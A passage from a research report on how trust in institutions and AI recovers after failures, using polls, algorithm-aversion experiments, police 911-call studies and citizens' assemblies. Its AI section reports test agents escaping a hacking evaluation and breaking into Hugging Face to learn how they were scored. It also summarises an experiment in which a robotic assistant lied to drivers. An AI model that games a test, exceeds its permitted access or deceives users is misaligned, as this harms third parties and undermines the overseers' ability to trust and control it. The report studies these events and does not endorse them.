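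The table compares the strategies. Only the last row covers how people reacted to a real abuse by the institution that was trying to make amends.

| Strategy | Main evidence | Outcome measured | Follow-up | Tested after an actual abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Desmet and colleagues found that it raised trust, but paying extra did not help after deliberate harm | Ratings and money given to the offender | One session | No, unfair splits in a game |
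| Voluntary inspections and penalties | Nakayachi and Watabe found that they restored trust almost fully | Ratings, intentions and money | One session | No, a product recall and a food scare |
| Imposed inspections and penalties | In the same experiments, they hardly restored trust but raised willingness to use the company | Ratings, intentions and money | One session | No |
| Penance and regulation | Dirks and colleagues found that they worked when people saw repentance | Ratings and decisions in a game | Within the experiment | No, a game and an invented executive |
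| Black doctors for Black men | Alsan and colleagues found that men accepted more tests | Behaviour | One visit | No, though Tuskegee was part of the background |
| Community monitoring of clinics | Christensen and colleagues found more clinic use and fewer Ebola deaths | Behaviour and health | More than two years | No, the problem was poor care |
| Community policing | Blair and colleagues found no clear gain | Attitudes and crime | After the programme had run | No single abuse |
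| Research law and apology after Tuskegee | The shortfall in visits outlasted the law by at least three years, and mistrust was still higher near Tuskegee a year after the apology | Behaviour and attitudes | Three to seven years for the law, one for the apology | Yes, but without a comparison group |

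## What AI failures do to trust, and attempts to repair it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI scored the test. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Despite the incident's prominence, polls show hardly any loss of public trust in AI.

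### Polls around the break-in

News of the hack came out around 23 July. A week later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans before and after the news whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 percent expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). The figure was 55 percent in March 2026, according to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and 53 percent at the end of September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

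A small rise could be hidden by sampling error. If two polls of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people find shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The March poll reached 1,397 adults. If the September poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is 3.7 points, and the true change was between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 2. Weighting the samples to match the population widens this range a little, but a large rise is still unlikely.

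The change since March is an imperfect measure of the break-in's effect, because opinion could have changed without it. Over the previous year, the share expecting more harm had grown by about a point a month. If opinion had been about to improve over the summer, the break-in could have cancelled the improvement and left the figure flat. The news reached the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group to test this.

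The question is also a poor measure of how the incident affected trust. Few people's daily lives depend on Hugging Face, so someone could lose all trust in OpenAI and still give Quinnipiac the same answer. Trust in the people who run AI companies would be a better measure. In September, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them, but one poll can't show whether that trust has changed.

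The incident's effect is even harder to isolate in other polls. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Both readings came after the break-in. The rise is also within the margin of error, and the September poll followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation that month over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30 percent of people were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024, but many other events in those twenty months could have contributed. Polls from just before and after robotaxi suspensions, such as Waymo's pause in driverless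 freeway rides in November 2026, are hard to find.

### A decline that began earlier

Americans were already losing confidence in AI before July. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found in May that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 percent, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason than accidents, since the share of these young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent over the same year. Gallup did not test whether one change caused the other.

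Attitudes toward AI changed more slowly over longer periods. The share of people worried about increased use of AI rose from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in June 2026, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found almost no change between April 2025 and March 2026 in how often people think they can trust AI-generated information.

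| Poll | What it measured | Earlier | Later | Can it show an effect of the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Only a large one |
| Reuters | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | No, both readings came after it |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) | No, the gap is too long |
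| Gallup | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (May 2026) | No, both readings came before it |
| The Star | Worried about increased use of AI | 68% (2023) | 73% (June 2026) | No, both readings came before it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Can trust AI's information only sometimes or hardly ever | 75% (April 2025) | 76% (March 2026) | No, both readings came before it |

This background movement makes the half-life of distrust difficult to estimate. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. These figures would suggest that trust recovered after a scandal in 2023 but fell sharply after one in 2025. The effect of an incident that moves opinion by three or four points will be hidden by swings of that size unless pollsters ask the same question every few weeks.

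There may also have been little trust left to lose. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. In Peru, the decline in care was concentrated in places that had supported the government. If the same pattern holds for AI, an incident should shift opinion most among people who favor AI. That group was small by June 2026, when 9 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, according to Roser.

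### Wary people who keep using it

The medical studies often treated falling use as evidence of distrust, but use of AI has grown while opinion of it has worsened. AP-NORC (2026) reports that daily use of chatbots rose from 6 to 11 percent of American adults between 2024 and 2026, and that use of AI search results rose from 7 to 15 percent. Yet 52 percent expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and 14 percent expected more good than harm.

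These answers are consistent with each other. A student can think that AI will destroy jobs and still use it for an essay, especially if her classmates do. Many search engines also put an AI answer at the top of the page whether or not anyone wants it, so people can read one without trusting it. What people let AI do, such as answer without being checked or see their medical records, would be a better measure of their trust than whether they use it. For services that people can't choose, such as a benefit office that uses an algorithm, the better measure is whether they apply.

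### One algorithm's mistake and the next algorithm

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied that decision in *Algorithmic Transference*. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In most of them, participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as Arkansas suddenly cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make the same kind of mistake in another state.

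People expected the second algorithm to fail more than they expected the second person to. In the Arkansas experiment, the ratings were 5.32 and 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was about the same in a sample matched to the American population and in one of people who had trained or worked in technology.

Three of the experiments also asked people whether they would apply for the service if they needed it. In the table, higher numbers mean people expected more mistakes or were more reluctant to apply. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups.

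| Service | Expected mistakes (algorithm / person) | $d$ | Reluctance to apply (algorithm / person) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 / 4.77 | 0.35 | 3.15 / 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Cash help for families | 5.24 / 4.24 | 0.63 | 3.97 / 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Consumer complaints | 5.32 / 4.40 | 0.65 | 4.36 / 3.56 | 0.52 |

If answers follow a bell curve, $d$ gives the chance that a random person who read about an algorithm gave a higher rating than a random person who read about a human:

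$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The chance is 50 percent with no effect, 60 percent for $d = 0.35$ and 68 percent for $d = 0.65$, so the effect is real but many individuals don't show it.

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see algorithms as all alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other (5.60) than people are (4.46), and this accounted statistically for most of the difference. When the researchers told participants that states use different contractors and that the algorithms have very little in common, participants no longer expected more mistakes from the algorithm than from the person. That result counts against the simpler explanation that people dislike algorithms. But the researchers had practically told participants not to generalise, so the test favoured their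 explanation.

A bigger limitation of the experiments is that every participant read about a failure. The results show that people generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's, but not how much either mistake reduced trust. Some participants may have been reluctant to let an algorithm handle their benefits before they read anything. The researchers also did not ask the same people again a month later, so the experiments do not show how long the reluctance lasts.

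The participants were also not obviously wrong. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire different firms. But many products today run on models from the same few companies, and a flaw in one model can appear in every service built on it. A person who reads that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice has good reason to be careful with another chatbot that runs on the same model, but less reason to distrust a program that reads mammograms.

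### Judging all AIs by one

A later pair of experiments did include people who read about no wrongdoing. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked about 720 Americans to read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for the delays. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly in other ways, such as breaking the law, and how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to do so.

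| Who was rated (1 to 7, higher is worse) | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| Chatbots in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |

About 63 percent of the damage to the chatbot's reputation spread to all chatbots, compared with 31 percent for the human assistant. This comparison is only suggestive because the difference between the two groups' changes (1.19 and 0.82) could be due to chance.

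In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The sabotage still harmed the reputation of AIs but no longer that of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may also reflect experience, since people have met thousands of humans and know that one saboteur is weak evidence about the rest. In the counting model of trust, a person with a long record of good experiences loses little trust when something goes wrong. If so, spillover between AIs should shrink as people get to know several of them well, and results from 2022 or 2024 may overstate it for someone who now uses chatbots every day.

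These ratings concern morality, which is only part of trust. A person might think chatbots capable of sabotage and still ask one for a recipe. The two sets of experiments complement each other because Longoni and colleagues studied errors, while Manoli and colleagues studied a deliberate harm. In both, participants also blamed systems that had done nothing wrong.

### Governments that accused their own citizens

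The stories in the benefit experiments came from real cases. Michigan's automated system wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud and seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. Longoni and colleagues used the story of one couple, whom the system accused when the wife was 30 weeks pregnant. The state fined them $10,000 and took their tax refunds three years in a row. They lost their van and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan later withdrew the charges and paid them back $6,000.

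Australia and the Netherlands had larger scandals of the same kind. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. It spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any gap as a possible overpayment. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The scheme would assume she had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 when she had truthfully reported nothing, and she would have to prove otherwise. The government eventually agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

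The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes because of a missing signature. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority's risk-scoring algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

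Both schemes surely reduced trust in the two governments, but it is hard to say by how much. Dutch trust in parliament rose early in the COVID-19 pandemic and fell again from 2021, so the fall could reflect the scandal, the end of the emergency, or both. Estimates of how many families stopped claiming benefits are also hard to find. Benefit offices probably have the records to produce one by comparing accused families' later claims with those of similar families the system never flagged. The comparison would have to account for the jobs and homes that some accused families lost, because those losses would change what they were entitled to.

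The nearest substitute is the experiment on cash help for families, whose 201 participants were all parents or expecting a child. Those who read about an algorithm's mistakes were about a point more reluctant to apply than those who read about a person's. They read only three sentences about strangers, so a parent whom the tax authority has driven into debt would presumably react much more strongly.

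It is also doubtful whether Robodebt's victims blame technology. The scheme's arithmetic was simple enough to do on paper, and ministers and officials chose to use it. As in Peru, the victims may mainly distrust the state.

### Malfunction or deceit

People forgive one mistake by a person fairly easily, but they seem less forgiving of an algorithm. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants attributed an algorithm's errors more to internal causes and a person's more to circumstances. A mistake that comes from how a system works will probably recur, so a machine's incompetence may damage trust much as a person's dishonesty does. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, and lost more confidence in it than in a human adviser who had also erred, except when the algorithm could learn.

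People do not readily assume that a machine has lied to them, though. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard asked people to rush a friend to hospital in a driving simulation. A robotic assistant falsely told them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When people asked why it had given them false information, the assistant gave one of several replies. None fully restored trust, but a bare "I am sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception. The researchers suggest that this is because people take false information from a robot to be a system fault unless it tells them otherwise. When the assistant did admit that it had lied, explaining why worked best.

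This resembles the result for the accountant accused of dishonesty, who also fared worse by admitting it. The unpleasant implication is again that a company whose system had deceived its users could restore more trust by letting them think a sensor had failed. Users would then address the wrong problem. They might double-check the sensor's readings when they should be asking whether the system is trying to manipulate them.

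In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents' conduct looks more like cheating than a malfunction, since they attacked another company to learn how their own test worked. OpenAI's part looks more like carelessness, because it did not know at first what its agents were doing. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If a court finds that OpenAI foresaw the danger and went ahead anyway, many people will probably come to see its part as disregard for others instead of carelessness.

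Concealment makes that shift more likely. In Australia, the royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging incomes in this way was not lawful. The government kept defending the scheme until 2019. A claimant who at first thought the computer had made a mistake then learned that officials had reason to know it would. Such a discovery should slow the recovery of trust, as lies did in the repeated money game. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI company.

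### The system or the company

When AI causes harm, people often blame whoever is responsible for the AI more than the AI itself. Manoli and colleagues describe a 513-person experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same harmful decision. They also cite studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. But in several studies of accidents, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers.

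According to research that Longoni and colleagues cite, consumers are more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when an employee did, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. An algorithm's failure can therefore reduce trust in many other algorithms while doing relatively little harm to the company behind it. That would weaken each company's incentive to be careful, since the rest of the industry would bear part of the harm from its carelessness.

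But Americans' distrust of AI companies is already high. Besides the 74 percent with little or no trust in the companies' leaders, Reuters found that 73 percent think the companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52 percent worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worry more about AI agents doing harm on their own, even though the poll came two months after news of agents doing such harm.

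Fixing an AI system may not restore trust in the company that made it. A company can retrain a model that gave false answers and show that the new version does better. But if people think the company knew about the faults when it released the old version, they will want to know what else it hasn't disclosed, and they can't learn that from a better model.

### Apologies from machines

Most experiments on repair have tested what the machine says. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), people worked alongside a robot that made repeated mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologised for each mistake, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. None of these replies fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, and its ratings for ability and integrity in particular stayed down. By the end, apologies, explanations and promises worked about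 equally well, and denials worked worst.

Denial understandably did poorly, because people had just watched the robot make the mistake. The limits of the other replies are consistent with the Uber experiment, in which a third apology could make things worse. Another mistake breaks a promise to improve. A chatbot that says "you're right, I apologise" and then repeats the error gives its user a reason to ignore its later apologies, even when they come with a real correction.

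Machines have an advantage over people here because their makers can change them and test the change, whereas a dishonest doctor can't be quickly retrained and shown to have improved. This may be why an algorithm's ability to learn protected it in the studies that Longoni and colleagues cite. But a change helps only if the new version is better and users believe that it differs from the old one. The spillover experiments suggest that many users will judge the new version by its predecessor, and a user who meets a new fault after each update might reasonably conclude that the maker's testing is unreliable.

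*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by 27 August OpenAI had released an explanation of how its agents carried out the break-in. The polls don't show that this reassured the public. In Reuters' polling, the share of people who see AI's impact as negative was slightly higher in September than in August, and few respondents are likely to have read a technical report. The explanation may have mattered more to security researchers and other companies, whom the polls don't cover.

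### Putting a person in charge

In one experiment, having a person make the final decision removed the extra distrust of algorithms. Longoni and colleagues told 304 people that either an algorithm or a person had got most of Michigan's disability benefits wrong. Those who read about the algorithm then rated the chance of mistakes under one of two arrangements in Ohio. They rated it at 5.39 if an algorithm made the final decision, and at 4.30 if an algorithm only made a first calculation and a person decided. The second rating was slightly below the 4.60 that people who had read about a person's failure gave to a person working alone.

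Polls show a similar pattern. Rutgers found that people are somewhat comfortable with AI helping make decisions as long as it doesn't have the final say, and that 59 percent want strict regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. These answers show what people say would reassure them, but a law might do less for their trust than they expect, as seems to have happened with the research reforms after Tuskegee.

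Participants in the Ohio experiment also had only a description, and did not know whether the person would have the time, information or authority to overrule the algorithm. The Dutch tax authority had staff who reviewed the applications its algorithm had flagged, but according to Amnesty International, the system gave them no information about why a family had received a high risk score.

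## Whether distrust lowers or raises participation in oversight

An official who can overrule an algorithm needs to know when it has gone wrong, and often only the people it affects can tell her. After an AI failure, those people may decide that reporting problems is pointless, or they may decide that the company needs watching. Research on calls to the police and on citizens' assemblies gives some idea of when to expect each reaction.

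### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change the organisation, which he called voice. Exit is usually easier if there is a decent competitor. But the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained the loudest.

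A person whose benefits depend on a government algorithm has to put up with it or complain about it if she wants the money, because she can't switch to another system the way someone fed up with a chatbot can in a minute.

Distrust may lower participation because complaining takes effort, which is wasted if nobody acts on the complaint. Someone who has just learned that a company hid a fault has good reason to expect it to ignore her, and she may also fear that it will use what she says against her. People whom Robodebt wrongly billed had to prove the mistake to the same government that had billed them.

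Distrust may instead raise participation, because people leave an institution alone when they trust it. Few people would spend an evening answering a consultation about a company they expected to behave well. *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) attributes this argument about American politics to the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. They think most people dislike politics and get involved only to stop corrupt politicians, much as they would take medicine. The Greenlandic women's lawsuit against Denmark is also consistent with this argument.

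The two arguments are easier to reconcile once we ask whom a person distrusts. Suppose she takes part if

$$pB > c + r$$

A person has reason to take part in oversight when $pB > c + r$, where $B$ is what a change would be worth to her, $p$ is the chance that taking part brings it about, $c$ is the value of the time it takes, and $r$ is the harm she expects from retaliation or misuse of her data. Suppose a correction is worth 200 dollars to her, a complaint to the regulator has a 10 percent chance of producing it, complaining takes 15 dollars' worth of her time, and $r$ is zero. The expected gain is 20 dollars, so she complains. If a scandal convinces her that the company is dangerous and doubles what the correction is worth to her, the gain rises to 40 dollars. But if she also concludes that the regulator serves the company and lowers her estimate of the chance to 2 percent, the gain falls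 to 8 dollars and she doesn't complain.

Distrust of the company should raise participation in oversight, and distrust of whoever receives the complaints should lower it. When the company receives the complaints about itself, these effects work in opposite directions.

### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

When the police commit the harm, people still have to report crimes to them. In October 2004, off-duty officers at a party in Milwaukee accused an unarmed Black man, Frank Jude, of stealing a police badge and beat him severely. The *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* broke the story on 6 February 2005, with a photograph of his swollen face.

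Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, examined 911 emergency calls in 596 Milwaukee neighbourhoods between March 2004 and December 2005. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and treats any later departure from it as the event's effect. They also controlled for the number of recorded crimes, since people make fewer calls when there is less to report.

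The story led to an estimated 22,200 fewer calls to the police over the following year. People made roughly 110,000 calls in that time, so the loss was about 17 percent of the expected total. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56 percent of the loss. Calls about car accidents, which have little to do with trust in the police, did not fall. Crime calls from Black neighbourhoods also did not fall in the weeks between the beating and the news. The police department fired nine officers a month after the story, but by this estimate calls took about a year to return to normal, and longer in Black neighbourhoods.

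The sociologists' result has not held up well. Zoorob's *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020) shows that it depends on the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story, which was a large outlier. The original model fitted a curve to the weeks after the story, and one outlier at the end can change the shape of the whole curve. Without that week, Zoorob found no statistically significant effect, and the raw number of calls was stable around the time of the story.

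Desmond and colleagues replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020) that calls should not have stayed stable. The story came out in February, when crime is at its lowest, and calls did not keep up as crime rose with the warmer weather. When they dropped the unusual week and controlled for temperature, calls again fell below the expected level, though this time they recovered within a few months.

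Adjusting for the weather is reasonable, but the effect disappears when one week is removed and comes back when one control is added, so Milwaukee alone is weak evidence. If calls did fall, they probably recovered faster than the original study found.

### Other cities

Zoorob later studied 25 well-known cases of police brutality in 22 American cities. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) reports that trust in the police fell after these cases and that many of them led to lasting protests. Yet the number of calls to the police about assaults, burglaries, thefts and gunshots hardly changed. Zoorob argues that people kept calling because they have nobody else to call.

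Few events have damaged the reputation of the American police as much as the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020. In *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd*, Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald (2022) looked for a sudden change in calls to the police that week in Los Angeles and New York. In Los Angeles, calls about disorder such as vandalism fell, mainly in neighbourhoods with a white majority. In New York, calls about disorder and property crime rose, as did calls about violent crime in some areas, especially those with a Black majority. The changes were short-lived in both cities.

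Those studies count calls, and a count mixes two things:

$$\text{calls} = \text{incidents} \times \text{share that people report}$$

The number of 911 calls depends on both how much crime occurs and how much of it people report. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by dividing all 911 calls in 13 cities by the number of gunshots detected by microphones. After George Floyd's murder, gunshots more than doubled and calls fell by nearly a quarter, so the ratio fell by over 50 percent and stayed low until the end of the year.

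That figure almost certainly exaggerates the loss of cooperation. Most 911 calls are not about gunfire, so if shootings double while burglaries and fights stay the same, the ratio of all calls to gunshots drops sharply even if people are as willing to call as before. When the economists counted only calls about shots, the ratio fell by 22 percent, which is probably closer to the truth. City Journal, a conservative magazine, objects that the measure may reflect less police activity instead of less trust. This objection is partly answered by one of the economists' checks, in which they excluded calls that police officers had probably started themselves and still found a drop in their main ratio.

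More direct evidence comes from a national survey of crime victims, in which those who did not go to the police give their reasons. After Floyd's murder, the share of incidents that went unreported mainly because the victim mistrusted the police rose by 1.6 percentage points, from roughly 12 percent. The share that went unreported because the victim thought the matter private or minor did not change. So some people stopped reporting crimes out of distrust, but most victims behaved as they had before.

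Smaller incidents seem to have smaller effects. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) studied police shootings in Minneapolis, comparing the blocks where they happened with nearby blocks. According to Ang and colleagues, the study found 3 to 6 percent more gunfire in the affected blocks but no change in calls, which implies that residents reported slightly less of it. People in the nearby blocks would also have heard about the shooting, so the comparison may miss part of the effect.

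### From emergency calls to AI incident reports

Reports of AI failures resemble 911 calls in that the authorities miss many problems unless members of the public speak up. They also pose the same counting problem, with a complication. Most people recognise a burglary, but a rejected job applicant may never find out that software turned her down. The number of reports is therefore

$$R = N \times s \times w$$

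where $N$ is the number of failures, $s$ is the share that someone notices and $w$ is the share of noticed failures that people report.

A scandal could raise $s$ and lower $w$ at the same time. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times a month, and people notice 10 percent of the failures and report 20 percent of those, which makes 20 reports. After a scandal, users look harder and notice 20 percent, but some have lost faith in the complaints office, so they report only 15 percent of what they notice. Reports rise to 30, and a regulator that saw only the total would think the scandal had made people more willing to report, when it had made them less willing.

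Avoiding this mistake requires an independent count of failures, which for gunfire comes from the microphones. For AI, it might come from logs that a company has to keep, or from auditors who test the system regularly. If the company controls the logs, though, the count depends on the same company whose failures it is supposed to reveal.

A 911 caller with a burglar in the house needs help at once and has nobody else to ask, whereas a person who reports a chatbot's bad medical advice usually gets nothing for it and can stop using the chatbot. Distrust should therefore reduce AI incident reports more than it reduces emergency calls. When reports go to the company at fault, distrust probably reduces them by at least as much as the small effects found in most police studies.

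A better comparison may be 311, the number Americans call about potholes and other non-urgent problems. Ang and colleagues cite one study in which 311 calls in New York fell after police used force and another that found no such effect in Los Angeles.

Milwaukee's residents had only the police to call, but a government can also set up an office for AI incidents with no ties to the industry. People who distrust an AI company might then report it more readily, if they think the office is independent and can act on reports.

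### Who wants to deliberate

Serving on a citizens' panel takes much more time than making a phone call, and nobody needs a panel in an emergency. If distrust makes people withdraw, distrustful people should be less likely to take part in these panels.

Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans in 2008 whether they would be more or less interested in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if they had more. Sixty-two percent said they would get more involved if politics were cleaner and less involved if it were dirtier. Only 8 percent showed the opposite pattern, which Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's theory predicts, and the other 30 percent gave the same answer to both questions. These answers strongly favour the view that distrust lowers participation, but they only show how people expect to react. People may also say they would take part in cleaner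 politics because it gives them a flattering excuse for not taking part now.

Two years earlier, in 2006, the same political scientists had invited people in 13 congressional districts to a real hour-long online discussion of immigration with their member of Congress. Sixty-five percent agreed in principle, and 34 percent of those who then received a date and time turned up. Multiplying the two gives a participation rate of about 22 percent, which is high, but everyone invited already belonged to a survey panel and so was used to answering questions.

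People who trusted the government more were more likely to agree. In the researchers' model, each additional point on an index of trust multiplied the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.186}$, or 1.20. That raises a 65 percent chance to 69 percent. Trust had no detectable effect on whether people who agreed then turned up, or on who attended overall. Trust in the particular member of Congress did not matter either, which is surprising if people decide based on whether they think the recipient will listen.

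Cynics, who agreed with statements such as "compromise in politics is really just selling out one's principles", were also more likely than others to accept the invitation. In a separate survey about an imaginary session, meeting a member of Congress had appealed to most people but not to cynics. Neblo and colleagues think the real invitation persuaded cynics that this politician, at least, wanted to hear from them. Cynics may instead have wanted to give a politician a hard time, but that would not explain why the imaginary meeting didn't appeal to them.

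Either way, the experiment suggests that distrustful people can still be persuaded to take part in oversight. An invitation for a specific date from someone with the power to act might persuade them, while a general appeal for the public's views on AI may have little effect.

### Who accepts an invitation to a citizens' assembly

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite thousands of people at random and then choose a balanced panel from those who accept. Often only around 5 percent accept, and Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, count this among four reasons to doubt that such panels represent the public. A panel can match the population by age, sex and region and still consist of people who are unusually willing to spend weekends in meetings.

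In Austria in 2024, the heiress Marlene Engelhorn invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents to help decide how to give away 25 million euros of her inheritance. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, reports that 14.2 percent registered, more than twice the rate for a climate assembly that the Austrian government had set up. Engelhorn's council had no official standing, so people did not need to trust the state to take part. It also had money to give away, and it paid members 1,200 euros per weekend, compared with 100 euros at the climate assembly. Any of these differences could explain the higher registration rate.

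People who were unhappy with how wealth is distributed in Austria were more likely to register. About 87 percent of those who registered thought the distribution was unfair, compared with roughly 75 percent of the population. Education mattered more. University graduates' share of registrants was 2.3 times their share of the population, while the share of people with only compulsory schooling was 0.4 times theirs.

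The Loop's *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?* describes a similar mixture in Ireland, where a study found that educated, politically interested or dissatisfied people were the most likely to engage with citizens' assemblies. Interest in politics and anger about it may therefore both lead people to join a panel, while people who feel neither tend not to take part.

Approving of an assembly is also different from joining one. In an online experiment in four Western European countries, Rojon and Pilet (2021) found that about a third of people both supported local citizens' panels and said they would take part. A far smaller share accept real invitations. Some people also drop out after being selected. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 American and Canadian assemblies,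 so a panel that was balanced when selected may be less balanced by the first meeting.

### How many people come forward

None of these studies links an AI incident to later participation, so predictions about AI have to start from rates in other fields, including those recorded after the medical abuses in Greenland and Peru.

| Form of participation | People who took part | Compared with | Approximate rate |
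|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an account to the Greenland inquiry | 354 | 4,000 women and girls with a coil by 1970 | 9% |
| Going to court over the Greenland coils | 143 | The same 4,000 | 4% |
| Joining Peru's register of victims | 6,794 | More than 260,000 sterilised women | 3% |
| Discussing immigration online with a member of Congress | 34% of the 65% who agreed | Members of a survey panel | 22% |
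| Registering for Engelhorn's council | 1,424 | 10,000 invited residents | 14% |
| Accepting an invitation to a typical citizens' assembly | Varies | Invited residents | 5% |

The rates for Greenland and Peru are rough because some of the women had consented and had nothing to report, and others had died before anyone asked. Some of those who spoke to the Greenland inquiry may also have received their coils after 1970. If half of the women in the comparison group had no complaint or had died, the true rates would be twice as high, but most people with a serious grievance would still never have come forward, even decades later and with sympathetic press coverage.

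Minor AI failures will presumably produce lower rates than these, because a person who got a wrong answer from a chatbot has lost much less than a woman whom doctors sterilised without her consent. The two kinds of invitation also reached people who had not thought of taking part, whereas people have to find an incident form themselves.

Figures on AI complaints and consultation responses need to be compared with the number of people who could have complained or responded before anyone can use them as base rates. Ten thousand complaints would be a lot from a million users and very few from a billion. Consultation responses are even harder to interpret, because one campaign can send thousands of nearly identical letters and a trade association may send a single reply on behalf of hundreds of companies.

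A regulator that receives complaints about several AI companies could test fairly easily how an incident affects complaint rates. It would compare complaints per user about the company in the news with those about its rivals, before and after the story. As in other difference-in-differences studies, the estimate would be too small if the story also shifted complaints about the rivals in the same direction.

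### Voters and signatories in 2026

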